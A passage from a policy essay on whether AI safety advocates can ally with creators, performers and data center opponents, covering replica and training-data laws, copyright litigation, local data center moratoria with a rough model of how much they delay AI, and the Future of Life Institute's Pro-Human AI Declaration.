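
Performers have had the most success with digital replicas. The 2023 strikes won them a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent for a replica and to pay for it. The writers' contract limited how studios could use AI but didn't settle whether anyone could train AI on scripts, and the Writers Guild reserved the right to argue that no one could.

The two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2024 extended these protections. Under AB 2602, a contract clause that lets a company replace a performer's work with a replica is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the use and the performer had no lawyer or union in the negotiation. AB 1836 requires companies to get permission from a dead performer's estate before using a replica of the performer in works such as films, games or recordings.

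The federal NO FAKES Act would go further and require online platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes of real people, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). In June, Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* that an open letter by SAG-AFTRA members supporting the bill had drawn 16,000 signatures. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill two days later. On November 21, the head of the talent agency CAA called for its passage while Congress was still debating its effect on free speech, according to Galindo (2026) in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its supporters will have to start again.

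OpenAI has endorsed the NO FAKES Act, which suggests that the bill wouldn't interfere much with frontier development. One of the bill's sponsors, Senator Thom Tillis, was the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. A politician can evidently back performers on digital replicas and still oppose the state laws that safety advocates depend on.

### AB 2013 and training-data disclosure

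California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data online. According to the Transparency Coalition (2024), a group that campaigns for such rules, the summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information. Developers must also say whether the data include copyrighted material. The law exempts national security and defense systems.

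Jacqui Irwin, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, presented it mainly as a way to help consumers decide whether to trust AI products. Creators had their own reason to support it, since they can't easily sue or ask for payment without evidence that a company used their work. On September 24, 2024, SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and the National Music Publishers Association joined the Transparency Coalition in asking Newsom to sign. The Dataset Providers Alliance, whose members license data to AI developers, joined them too. Its members would gain customers if disclosure pushed companies toward paying for data, so the alliance openly had what Yandle would call a bootlegger's interest in the bill.

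Nearly every major technology lobbying group opposed AB 2013, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that it could expose trade secrets, according to San Jose Inside's *Legislative Battle with AI Industry Shifts to CA Senate*. The Assembly first passed it 56 to 8. The final votes in August were 75 to 0 and 38 to 0, according to Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*. Such margins are easier to get for a bill that requires a "high-level summary" than for one that can block a release.

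Most artists can't learn from a general summary of training data whether a company used their work. AB 412, a bill sponsored by SAG-AFTRA and the Concept Art Association, would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their registered works. The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI, SAG-AFTRA back AI Copyright Transparency Act in Sacramento* describes a tool for querying the developer. The Assembly passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. The California Legislature's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists creators' associations and labor groups among the supporters and industry associations among the opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed it, arguing that small developers couldn't afford to comply and large companies would benefit.

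Elon Musk's xAI is asking the courts to strike down AB 2013, California's AI training-transparency law, arguing among other things that forced disclosure violates its right to free speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law during the case and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, has argued that transparency laws can break up companies' "information monopolies" (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

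Safety advocates have a direct interest in this case because SB 53, like AB 2013, makes companies publish information they might prefer to keep private. A broad free-speech ruling for xAI could give developers an argument against frontier safety laws. Creators defending AB 2013 are therefore also defending the state's power to require disclosure, which both groups need.

### The British fight over an opt-out

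In Britain, creators fought the government over whether AI companies should need permission to train on their work. A consultation that opened in December 2024 set out four options: leave the law alone, strengthen licensing requirements, let AI companies train on anything, or let them train on anything whose owner hadn't opted out. The government preferred the last option. Musicians and authors objected that they would have to find and refuse every company that might want their work, and that refusing would not affect models already trained on it.

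Of the more than 10,000 people who responded to the consultation, 3 percent supported the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Respondents chose to take part, and creators had campaigned hard, so the figure is better evidence of how well creators organized than of what Britons thought.

The House of Lords then used an unrelated data bill to press the issue. Members led by Beeban Kidron, a film director and peer, repeatedly added requirements for AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they used, but the House of Commons removed them each time. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 without those requirements. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), the government agreed instead to publish a report and an economic assessment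 by March 18, 2026.

The British government dropped its preference for an opt-out system for AI training but didn't choose an alternative. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) concludes that companies still need a license to copy protected works for commercial AI training in Britain. In August the government answered a petition for compulsory disclosure by promising to look at "best practice", according to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*. It also promised a summer consultation on digital replicas, but on October 13 the chair of a parliamentary committee was still asking when it would start and which minister was responsible for AI and copyright, according to the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026).

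The British campaign blocked a policy that creators disliked but hasn't won the disclosure law they wanted. The outcome resembles the defeat of the American moratorium on state AI laws, and it fits Leicht's view that broad opposition is better at stopping laws than writing them.

The victory is also limited, because companies can train their models abroad. Getty Images, which sells photographs, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training when it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

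### What the courts have done to training data

American courts matter more for frontier models, and much of the litigation there is about *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the market for the original.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies can train on books they buy legally, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* (2025) reports that Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files but did not agree to retrain its models. Another judge gave final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B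 Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91 percent of the books by then. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed.

Meta also won a fair use ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but lawyers disagree about what it means. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* describes the two decisions as a trend in favor of AI companies. In law professor Jorge Contreras's (2026) summary, the court said that training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of the plaintiffs' "poor lawyering." If that is right, better-prepared plaintiffs could win the next case.

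A copyright owner won the first US appeals court ruling on AI training. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit decided that the startup Ross Intelligence had no right to train its legal search engine on summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Kevin Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) represents the rights holders' view. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, and Ross had copied the material to build a direct competitor. Writers also disagree about the ruling, which the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls a "disservice to fair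 use".

Music publishers suing Anthropic argue that it trained Claude on the lyrics to 499 songs, and that AI-written lyrics now flood streaming services and shrink the market for human songwriters. The court heard the argument on October 21 and had not ruled by October 24, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that the judge seemed open to Anthropic's defense.

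So far, these cases give little support to Barnett's fear that copyright law would keep useful data from alignment researchers. No American court has limited a developer to training on old or freely licensed works. Under Alsup's ruling, a safety team can buy a book and train on it. The settlement made piracy expensive. That could hurt independent researchers who relied on pirate libraries, but a well-funded laboratory can afford legal copies.

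Britain is another partial test, because it already requires licenses for commercial training. It also has the AI Security Institute, which, according to Transformer, has recruited leading technical staff from AI laboratories to evaluate models. Evaluators can test a model without training a new one on copyrighted books, and British law has an exception for non-commercial research. Much safety work would therefore continue under a stricter copyright regime than America's. The test is partial because British evaluators can study models that companies trained elsewhere. If every large country required a license for every work, there might be fewer good models to study.

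Copyright hasn't noticeably slowed frontier AI. John Maxwell had suggested that license fees would leave companies with less profit and less reason to hurry. By that reasoning, the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025 should have had some effect, but the company released much more capable models in 2026. A single payment for past piracy is different from a permanent fee, but there is no evidence yet that copyright law can give safety researchers more time.

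The concern that copyright favors rich companies has better support. Ross shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, years before the courts decided it. Anthropic paid one of the largest copyright settlements in history and kept growing. Antitrust campaigners would see this advantage for rich companies as a serious flaw in a licensing system. Safety advocates could reasonably disagree with each other about it, since fewer frontier developers would be easier to regulate but each would have more power.

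### Where safety advocates stood

Safety advocates have most clearly helped creators on replicas. Some signed letters calling for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, which resemble the replicas that performers want to control. There is less evidence that they have helped on training data. None of the six organizations that signed the September 2024 letter supporting AB 2013 works mainly on catastrophic risk, though six signatures are too few to show that safety groups ignored the bill. When the Great American AI Act threatened to override AB 2013 in 2026, Brad Carson and Brendan Steinhauser opposed the whole package without mentioning training data.

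Some doubts about working with artists have grown. Minh Nguyen, who had argued for the alliance better than most, wanted safety advocates to approach the ArtStation protesters in 2022. Three years later, he told Transformer that an alliance with wider anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation, though his example was water use by data centers rather than copyright.

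Anthropic's gift to Public First Action may also make copyright an awkward subject for safety advocates, because the company is a defendant in several of the most important copyright cases. Nobody has shown that the money has kept a safety group quiet about it, but copyright is a better test of such a group's independence than most issues.

AI companies have also made separate deals with rights holders. By late August 2026, two of the three major record labels had settled with the music generator Udio and one had settled with its rival Suno, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A label that earns license fees from an AI company has less reason to want that company restricted. Individual musicians may not share the label's interest, and they may receive little of the money.

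### "Protecting everyone"

The best example of creators helping safety advocates is the group of entertainers who told Newsom that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone." The bill offered them no licensing fees and no control over replicas of themselves. Their support wasn't purely altruistic, since a disaster would hurt actors too, but everyone else would have shared any benefit they received.

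A more cynical explanation is that the campaign built influence for SAG-AFTRA's own bills. The dates partly support this. Newsom had already signed the two replica bills, but AB 2013 was still awaiting his signature, and the letter supporting it came out on the same day as the Hollywood letter. He signed AB 2013 on September 28 and vetoed SB 1047 the next day. He signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013* (2024), so a union that seemed to speak for the public on AI had many chances to use that reputation. The union later used similar language for its own cause when the cover of its magazine, SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), advertised the NO FAKES Act with the words "Protecting Everyone".

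But SB 1047 was a strange choice for a union trying to please the governor. Newsom was under heavy pressure to veto it, and no legislator had voted against AB 2013 in the final votes, so that bill hardly needed the help. The Hollywood letter also came from individual entertainers, many of whom had little to gain from the union's standing in Sacramento. The phrase on the magazine cover is common enough that its use there could be a coincidence.

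Most of the signatories were probably sincere, and the union probably also saw an advantage in being heard on AI. Its later choices are better evidence of its priorities. SAG-AFTRA did not register support for SB 53 in 2025. According to the union's magazine, its delegates to the AFL-CIO's June 2026 convention spoke for one resolution on global AI standards and another on the NO FAKES Act, so it hasn't confined itself to performers' issues. But its members have put far more visible effort into NO FAKES. Their letter drew roughly twice as many signatures as the petition for SB 1047, partly because the NO FAKES campaign was national and the SB 1047 campaign was limited to one state.

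## Opposition to data centers

Opposition to data centers is the largest campaign against AI companies and probably the least centralized. In the spring of 2026, a petition against a proposed data center in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, about 30 times as many as the actors' letter for the NO FAKES Act. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the research project Data Center Watch found 843 opposition groups in 49 states, all but Hawaii. Safety advocates have more reason to care about this campaign than about copyright, because frontier models need enormous amounts of computing power. If people who worry about their electricity bills are also slowing the most dangerous AI work, they and safety advocates could help each other without agreeing.

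### Bills, water, noise and secrecy

The complaints differ from place to place. In Box Elder County, Utah, which gave Donald Trump nearly 80 percent of its vote in 2024, many people object to a 40,000-acre data center project because of its tax breaks and its likely effects on the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Voters in Monterey Park, a left-leaning city in California, permanently banned data centers to protect their air, water and health. Teirstein and Yoder, who report both cases, describe the opposition as many separate local fights. Even neighbors at the same meeting may have come for different reasons, such as light pollution, greenhouse gases or fear of AI itself.

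According to Jacobin, homeowners in Festus, Missouri, shouted down politicians who supported data centers, and teenagers and their parents packed a zoning meeting in DeKalb County, Georgia.

Many opponents also resent the secrecy of the deals. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Tech Oversight Project's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026) describes roadside signs in Oklahoma that read "NDAs Betray". It also reports that Virginia expects to lose $1.6 billion in sales and use taxes in one year through data center exemptions. Residents want to know who is building next door and who will pay for the power lines. Safety advocates also want companies to be more open, but about the results of tests on their models.

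Anger about data centers had begun to affect elections by November 2025, when Georgia Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates the state's utilities. But the issue may not stay bipartisan. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that the opposition reminded him of the early campaign against fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock. Many Republicans opposed fracking at first, then changed sides as the industry and their party's leaders presented the campaign as an environmentalist ploy. New York banned fracking in 2014, and Beauchamp expected other states to follow, but only five states have a ban today.

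### What the counts measure

Data Center Watch is the usual source for figures on blocked projects. It belongs to 10a Labs, an AI company, and sells detailed reports on the political risks of projects. It adds up the publicly disclosed values of projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Another firm, Relae, counts only cancellations (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

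| Period | Source | Projects | Disclosed or estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Not given here | $98 billion blocked or delayed |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | "Dozens" | $152 billion or $156 billion blocked or delayed |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | 75 | About $130 billion blocked or delayed |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion blocked or delayed |
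| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion canceled |

Both totals for 2025 come from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, which doesn't explain why they differ. Nearly two-thirds of either total came from a single quarter, so a few very large projects can probably change the figures greatly. The fall between the first and second quarters of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the opposition was losing strength.

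These figures are a better measure of conflict than of lost computing power. They include projects that opponents delay for as little as two months as well as those they stop. Each project is valued at what the developer says it will spend, often over many years, and some developers would never have raised the money. Relae, which uses a stricter count, recorded 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and used zoning bans against four more, and developers withdrew the other five.

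The counts may also be too low. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) points out that local and state governments increasingly restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one. If a developer avoids a county because of its rules, there is no project to count.

The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It rose by only ten in the next quarter. The opposition may have run out of new places to organize, though existing groups could still be growing. Signatures are even more concentrated than projects, since the Tennessee petition accounted for more than a third of the Change.org signatures that Data Center Watch counted that quarter.

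### Moratoria and ballot measures

State legislators responded by filing more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on data centers. Its legislature passed one for those that need at least 20 megawatts of power, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* quotes her letter to legislators, in which she called a pause "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay. Mills cited that project's strong local support. She and the bill's sponsor agreed about electricity rates and the environment, and neither was trying to affect what AI models can do.

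New York's legislature also passed a one-year moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul wouldn't say whether she would sign it, then ordered her own on July 14. Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* describes her order as the first statewide moratorium in the country. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, it stops the state for up to a year from issuing environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Officials are to use that time to work out how to measure the data centers' environmental effects.

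Republicans have acted too. In August, Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, froze approvals for data centers seeking to connect to the grid until the state finishes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, instead offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet a set of standards, but the state Senate hasn't passed them into law.

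On November 3, 2026, voters in 40 of 41 local ballot contests chose to limit data centers or express opposition to them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures that passed, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters defeated a proposal to review certain developments, including data centers.

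Opponents won 98 percent of these contests, but the places that voted don't represent American towns as a whole. Ohio held 21 of the 40 contests that opponents won, and places where nobody objects to a data center rarely vote on one. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The measures dealt with land, taxes, power and water, and none set rules for AI models.

The results still impressed national politicians. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) describes the backlash as a crucial part of the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. Later that month, several leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, urged a national moratorium. More than 200 environmental groups had already asked for one, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*.

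The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would stop upgrades as well as new construction. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticizes it for treating frontier AI sites and ordinary cloud computing alike. A bill limited to frontier AI sites would burden hospitals and banks much less and could restrict frontier training just as tightly. But it would do nothing for people who live beside an ordinary data center, so most of the current campaigners would have little reason to support it.

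### Where the computing goes

A local ban slows AI only if the blocked company can't get the same computing power elsewhere at about the same time. Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* calls state control over data centers "largely an illusion" for this reason. Masley makes the same point about counties, which often compete for projects that other counties have rejected. He has the impression that the big AI companies mostly move on without fighting a rejection.

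Developers do fight for a site when it is important enough. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 residents, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township and forced a settlement that let construction begin. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, think opponents do best against early, speculative proposals that might never have been built anyway. This would explain how opponents can block so many projects while construction keeps accelerating, as Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports.

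In *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, Jamison (2026) expects the November elections to push developers into less suitable places, where they will pay more and wait longer for electricity.

Electricity is often the main constraint on building data centers. The research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centers, needing 16 gigawatts, that developers planned to finish in 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that 30 to 50 percent would be late because of power shortages, scarce grid equipment and local opposition. A quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed a source of power, and builders had started on only 5 of the 16 gigawatts, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026). A one-year moratorium barely delays a project that would have spent that year waiting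 for a grid connection. By the same reasoning, the federal law that speeds up permits for power lines and power plants may help frontier AI more than dozens of township bans hinder it.

The purpose of a data center also matters. Training a frontier model is a single job that ties up a very large number of chips for weeks or months, and it can be done far from any city if the site has land and power. Serving users, which engineers call *inference*, means running the finished model each time someone sends a request, and companies can spread this work over many sites. Masley thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Most are far from large numbers of angry neighbors, though xAI's Colossus in Memphis is an exception.

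He concludes that the backlash mostly restricts inference. AI then becomes slower and more expensive for the public, while the companies keep training more capable models. This is a bad outcome for safety advocates, since people would also have less direct experience of what the models can do.

The separation between training and inference isn't complete, however. Companies pay for training partly with money from customers, so a shortage of inference capacity could eventually reduce the training budget. A laboratory that uses its own models to do research also needs inference for that work, which is what safety advocates fear most. But a company short of chips will probably cut its customers' access before its researchers'.

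### How long a ban might delay AI

Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies don't build any of the blocked data centers elsewhere, so the real delay would be shorter. Masley gives the result without the calculation. A simple model can produce a similar number:

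delay in hours = 8,760 × S × L × C × T

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The other terms are fractions:

- *S* is the banned area's share of the computing capacity that the world would have added that year.
- *L* is the share of that capacity that companies really lose, after subtracting whatever they build elsewhere or would have finished late anyway.
- *C* is the share of AI progress that comes from adding computing power, as opposed to better algorithms and data.
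- *T* is how much of the cut reaches frontier development. If a company loses 10 percent of its new capacity but reduces the growth of its training and research capacity by only 2 percent, *T* is 0.2.

Suppose that the United States adds half of the world's new capacity, split equally among the states, so that *S* is 1 percent for one state. Suppose also that companies build nothing elsewhere, that computing accounts for half of AI progress, and that *T* is 0.2 because companies protect their training. The delay is then 8,760 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 9 hours, which is within Narayanan's range. These inputs are round guesses, and Narayanan may have used quite different ones. The table changes them one or two at a time and keeps *C* at one half.

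| One-year ban | S | L | T | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average state, nothing moves | 1% | 100% | 0.2 | 9 hours |
| Average state, companies replace 80% of the capacity elsewhere | 1% | 20% | 0.2 | 2 hours |
| A leading data center state, nothing moves | 10% | 100% | 0.2 | 4 days |
| Whole country, companies protect training | 50% | 100% | 0.2 | 18 days |
| Whole country, training suffers equally | 50% | 100% | 1 | 3 months |
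| Whole country, training suffers equally, half the capacity moves abroad | 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 weeks |

A national ban on new data centers would do much more than 50 times as much damage to AI progress as one state's ban if companies could no longer protect the computing capacity they use for training. Companies can easily absorb the loss of 1 percent of their new capacity by making customers wait a little. If they lost half of it, they would have to choose between giving capacity to their researchers and giving it to the customers who fund the research. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would make that choice harder because it also bans upgrades, so companies couldn't make up the loss by putting newer chips into old buildings.

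The model leaves out several factors. A large data center usually needs more than a year to get power after it has its permits, so much of the delay would come after the ban had ended. The bill's moratorium would last until Congress acted, which could take several years, and the delay would grow accordingly. But companies with less computing power would try harder to save it. Schneier and Sanders note that Chinese laboratories are already finding ways to make advanced models smaller and cheaper to run. If algorithms became more important than the model assumes, every figure in the table would shrink.

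Opponents of the national bill also expect it to have a large effect. "Pausing data centers is pausing AI," write Koopman and Frazier in *The problem with pausing data centers*, but they argue that the pause wouldn't provide time for safety. A three-month delay would be useful if governments used it to write rules or negotiate a treaty, but would otherwise achieve very little. State bans would cause a delay of only a few days even if Narayanan's figure is ten times too low, so it hardly matters whether anyone would use that time well.

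### Moratoria as a substitute for other laws

Masley also worries that a moratorium, however many hours it gains, will satisfy voters and make a bill on frontier models look unnecessary. He imagines one candidate who wants strict regulation of AI to prevent catastrophes and another who wants to ban data centers, and fears that voters would consider the second one tougher. He says commentators already treat moratoria as the tough position and the regulation of models as the one friendlier to the companies.

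Schneier and Sanders have a similar concern about corporate power. They suspect that AI companies would rather argue about how fast they build data centers than about how their products affect medicine, teaching or law.

Masley also thinks exaggerated environmental claims make it harder to explain the danger of advanced AI, because people who believe that every chatbot question wastes a lot of water have trouble believing that the chatbot is powerful. He adds that if opposition spreads computing across many small buildings or sends it abroad, governments will find it harder to see who is training which models. He holds these views tentatively, and says a national moratorium with strict export controls could change his mind. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill contains versions of both, so his objection applies much more to local bans than to that bill, which is the proposal safety advocates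 are most likely to hear about.

Astra Taylor answers that a moratorium gives opponents the leverage to get better laws. Some safety advocates reason similarly. The LessWrong post *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* treats a moratorium as tolerable, though not good policy, if safety advocates get a say in its terms. For example, an advocate might persuade a county commissioner to include in a data center ban a clause that keeps untested AI models out of the county. The author expects companies to challenge such a clause and mainly wants it to get people asking what an "untested model" is.

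AI Now makes the more practical suggestion that a federal moratorium include provisions against preemption. This would protect the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and all other state AI laws, without disadvantaging people who live near data centers.

So far, the campaign against data centers has used its leverage mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Texas wants an audit and New York wants environmental measurements. Voters in Perry, Ohio, got financial guarantees from developers who seek tax breaks, and those in Grove City got community-impact standards and a vote on large projects. Congress made large data centers pay for grid upgrades. These are real concessions, and they are what most opponents asked for, but none of them restricts the AI models that companies train.

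A few people are trying to turn the backlash toward AI itself. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), published by an environmental nonprofit nine days after the election, proposes a "Limits to AI Act" to address threats to humanity and nature. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI and that targeting chips is the way to get one. Chips are a better target than buildings for slowing AI, because a company that moves to another state still needs them. But his claim about voters is hard to reconcile with the reasons data center opponents gave Gallup, which were mostly about resources, costs and quality of life.

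### Politicians who support both

If Masley is right about crowding out, politicians who back moratoria would lose interest in regulating models. Sanders instead followed his data center bill with a proposal to ban superintelligence. However, Asterisk notes that a statement he made supporting the moratorium began with the environment and electricity, then covered jobs, and mentioned AI safety last. He may have thought this order would persuade more people, which would be some evidence of what the public wants from the bill. Sanders had also worried about extinction for some time, so he isn't a typical supporter of a moratorium.

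Hochul is a more typical politician, and her record supports both sides of the argument. She signed New York's frontier safety law and paused large data centers seven months later, so she has backed both kinds of restriction. But she also weakened the safety law, and a governor who does that can still look tough on AI companies by stopping construction, much as Masley fears.

Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, but they disagreed on the federal bill to speed up power projects. Evidently, a senator can defend a state's right to regulate AI without trying to slow construction.

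Voters don't seem to demand a choice between restricting data centers and regulating AI safety. In the Oregon poll, most supporters of a construction ban also wanted safety tests, though the pollsters didn't ask which they would give up. Illinois enacted its frontier safety law in the same month as New York's moratorium, when opposition to data centers was already intense. This is weak evidence that such opposition doesn't crowd out safety legislation, but a better test would be a state that paused construction first and considered a frontier law afterward.

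A direct comparison isn't yet possible in Congress, which hasn't voted on the FRONTIER Act or a national data center moratorium, but it is possible in New York. State legislators there serve two-year terms, so nearly the same people voted on the RAISE Act in June 2025 and on the data center moratorium a year later. Both bills passed, so many legislators must have supported both. Comparing the two roll calls name by name would show whether supporters of the moratorium were any more likely than their colleagues to have voted for the RAISE Act.

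## Coalitions built on purpose: the Pro-Human AI Declaration and Humans First

Most politicians who support both data center limits and frontier safety laws seem to have reached that position on their own. Since late 2025, some safety organizations have tried to build a wider alliance. The Future of Life Institute has used joint statements, and the Center for AI Safety has created the campaign group Humans First.

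### The superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute released its call to ban superintelligence on October 22, 2025. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) names Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon among the signers. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The signatories didn't all mean the same thing by superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt said that when big tech companies talk about building it, they mean AI that will "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". A law that used the institute's definition wouldn't cover the products he was describing. They had signed a call for a "prohibition", but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who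 also signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This is what Critch means by a conflationary alliance, and it would be hard to keep together once someone had to write definitions into a bill.

The institute also overstated its support. Its co-founder Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5 percent of respondents in its poll supported the status quo of unregulated development. A better figure from the same poll is the 64 percent, still a large majority, who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The demand was already familiar when Sanders and Casar proposed a ban eleven months later.

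### The New Orleans meeting

From January 26 to 28, 2026, the institute gathered about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to agree on a longer text. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives. None of them had known who else was coming. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers couldn't attend but helped with the drafting. She said her union could press lawmakers on child safety by itself, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined in.

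The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 it had published 23 principles for AI research, whose supporters included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies are so large and rich that their views tend to take over any meeting they attend. Without companies present, the group agreed quickly, and 94 percent of those attending approved even the least popular point. But the institute had chosen the guests, so the vote is weak evidence of how far their members would agree.

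The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on March 4. According to its press release, Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the text contains 33 principles under five headings:

- Keeping humans in charge
- Avoiding concentration of power
- Protecting the human experience
- Human agency and liberty
- Responsibility and accountability for AI companies

Its signers range from Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, to Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, also signed, although the industry was excluded from the meeting. The website counts 313 organizations, but that number deserves little weight because more than a dozen names on the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles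 on AI* (2026) page appear twice, and one entry reads only "Self".

### What the declaration would put into law

Some of the principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* are nearly ready for a bill, while others would fit almost any policy.

| Principle | What it asks for | How close it is to a law |
|---|---|---|
| Bot-or-not labeling | Clear labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work | Close; California's SB 942 already deals with marking such content |
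| Pre-deployment safety testing | Tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts or worsen mental illness | Close, once someone sets a passing mark |
| Off-switch | A way for operators to shut down powerful systems promptly | Close; SB 1047 contained a version |
| Personal liability | Criminal penalties for executives over catastrophic harm or prohibited products aimed at children | Fairly close, but another law must first say which products are prohibited |
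| No superintelligence race | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | A clear aim, but a law must define superintelligence and say who judges consensus and buy-in |
| Shared prosperity | Benefits that people share "broadly" | Far; a tax, a cash payment or a wage rule could each qualify |
| Genuine value creation | AI that solves "real problems" | Not a rule that a court could apply |

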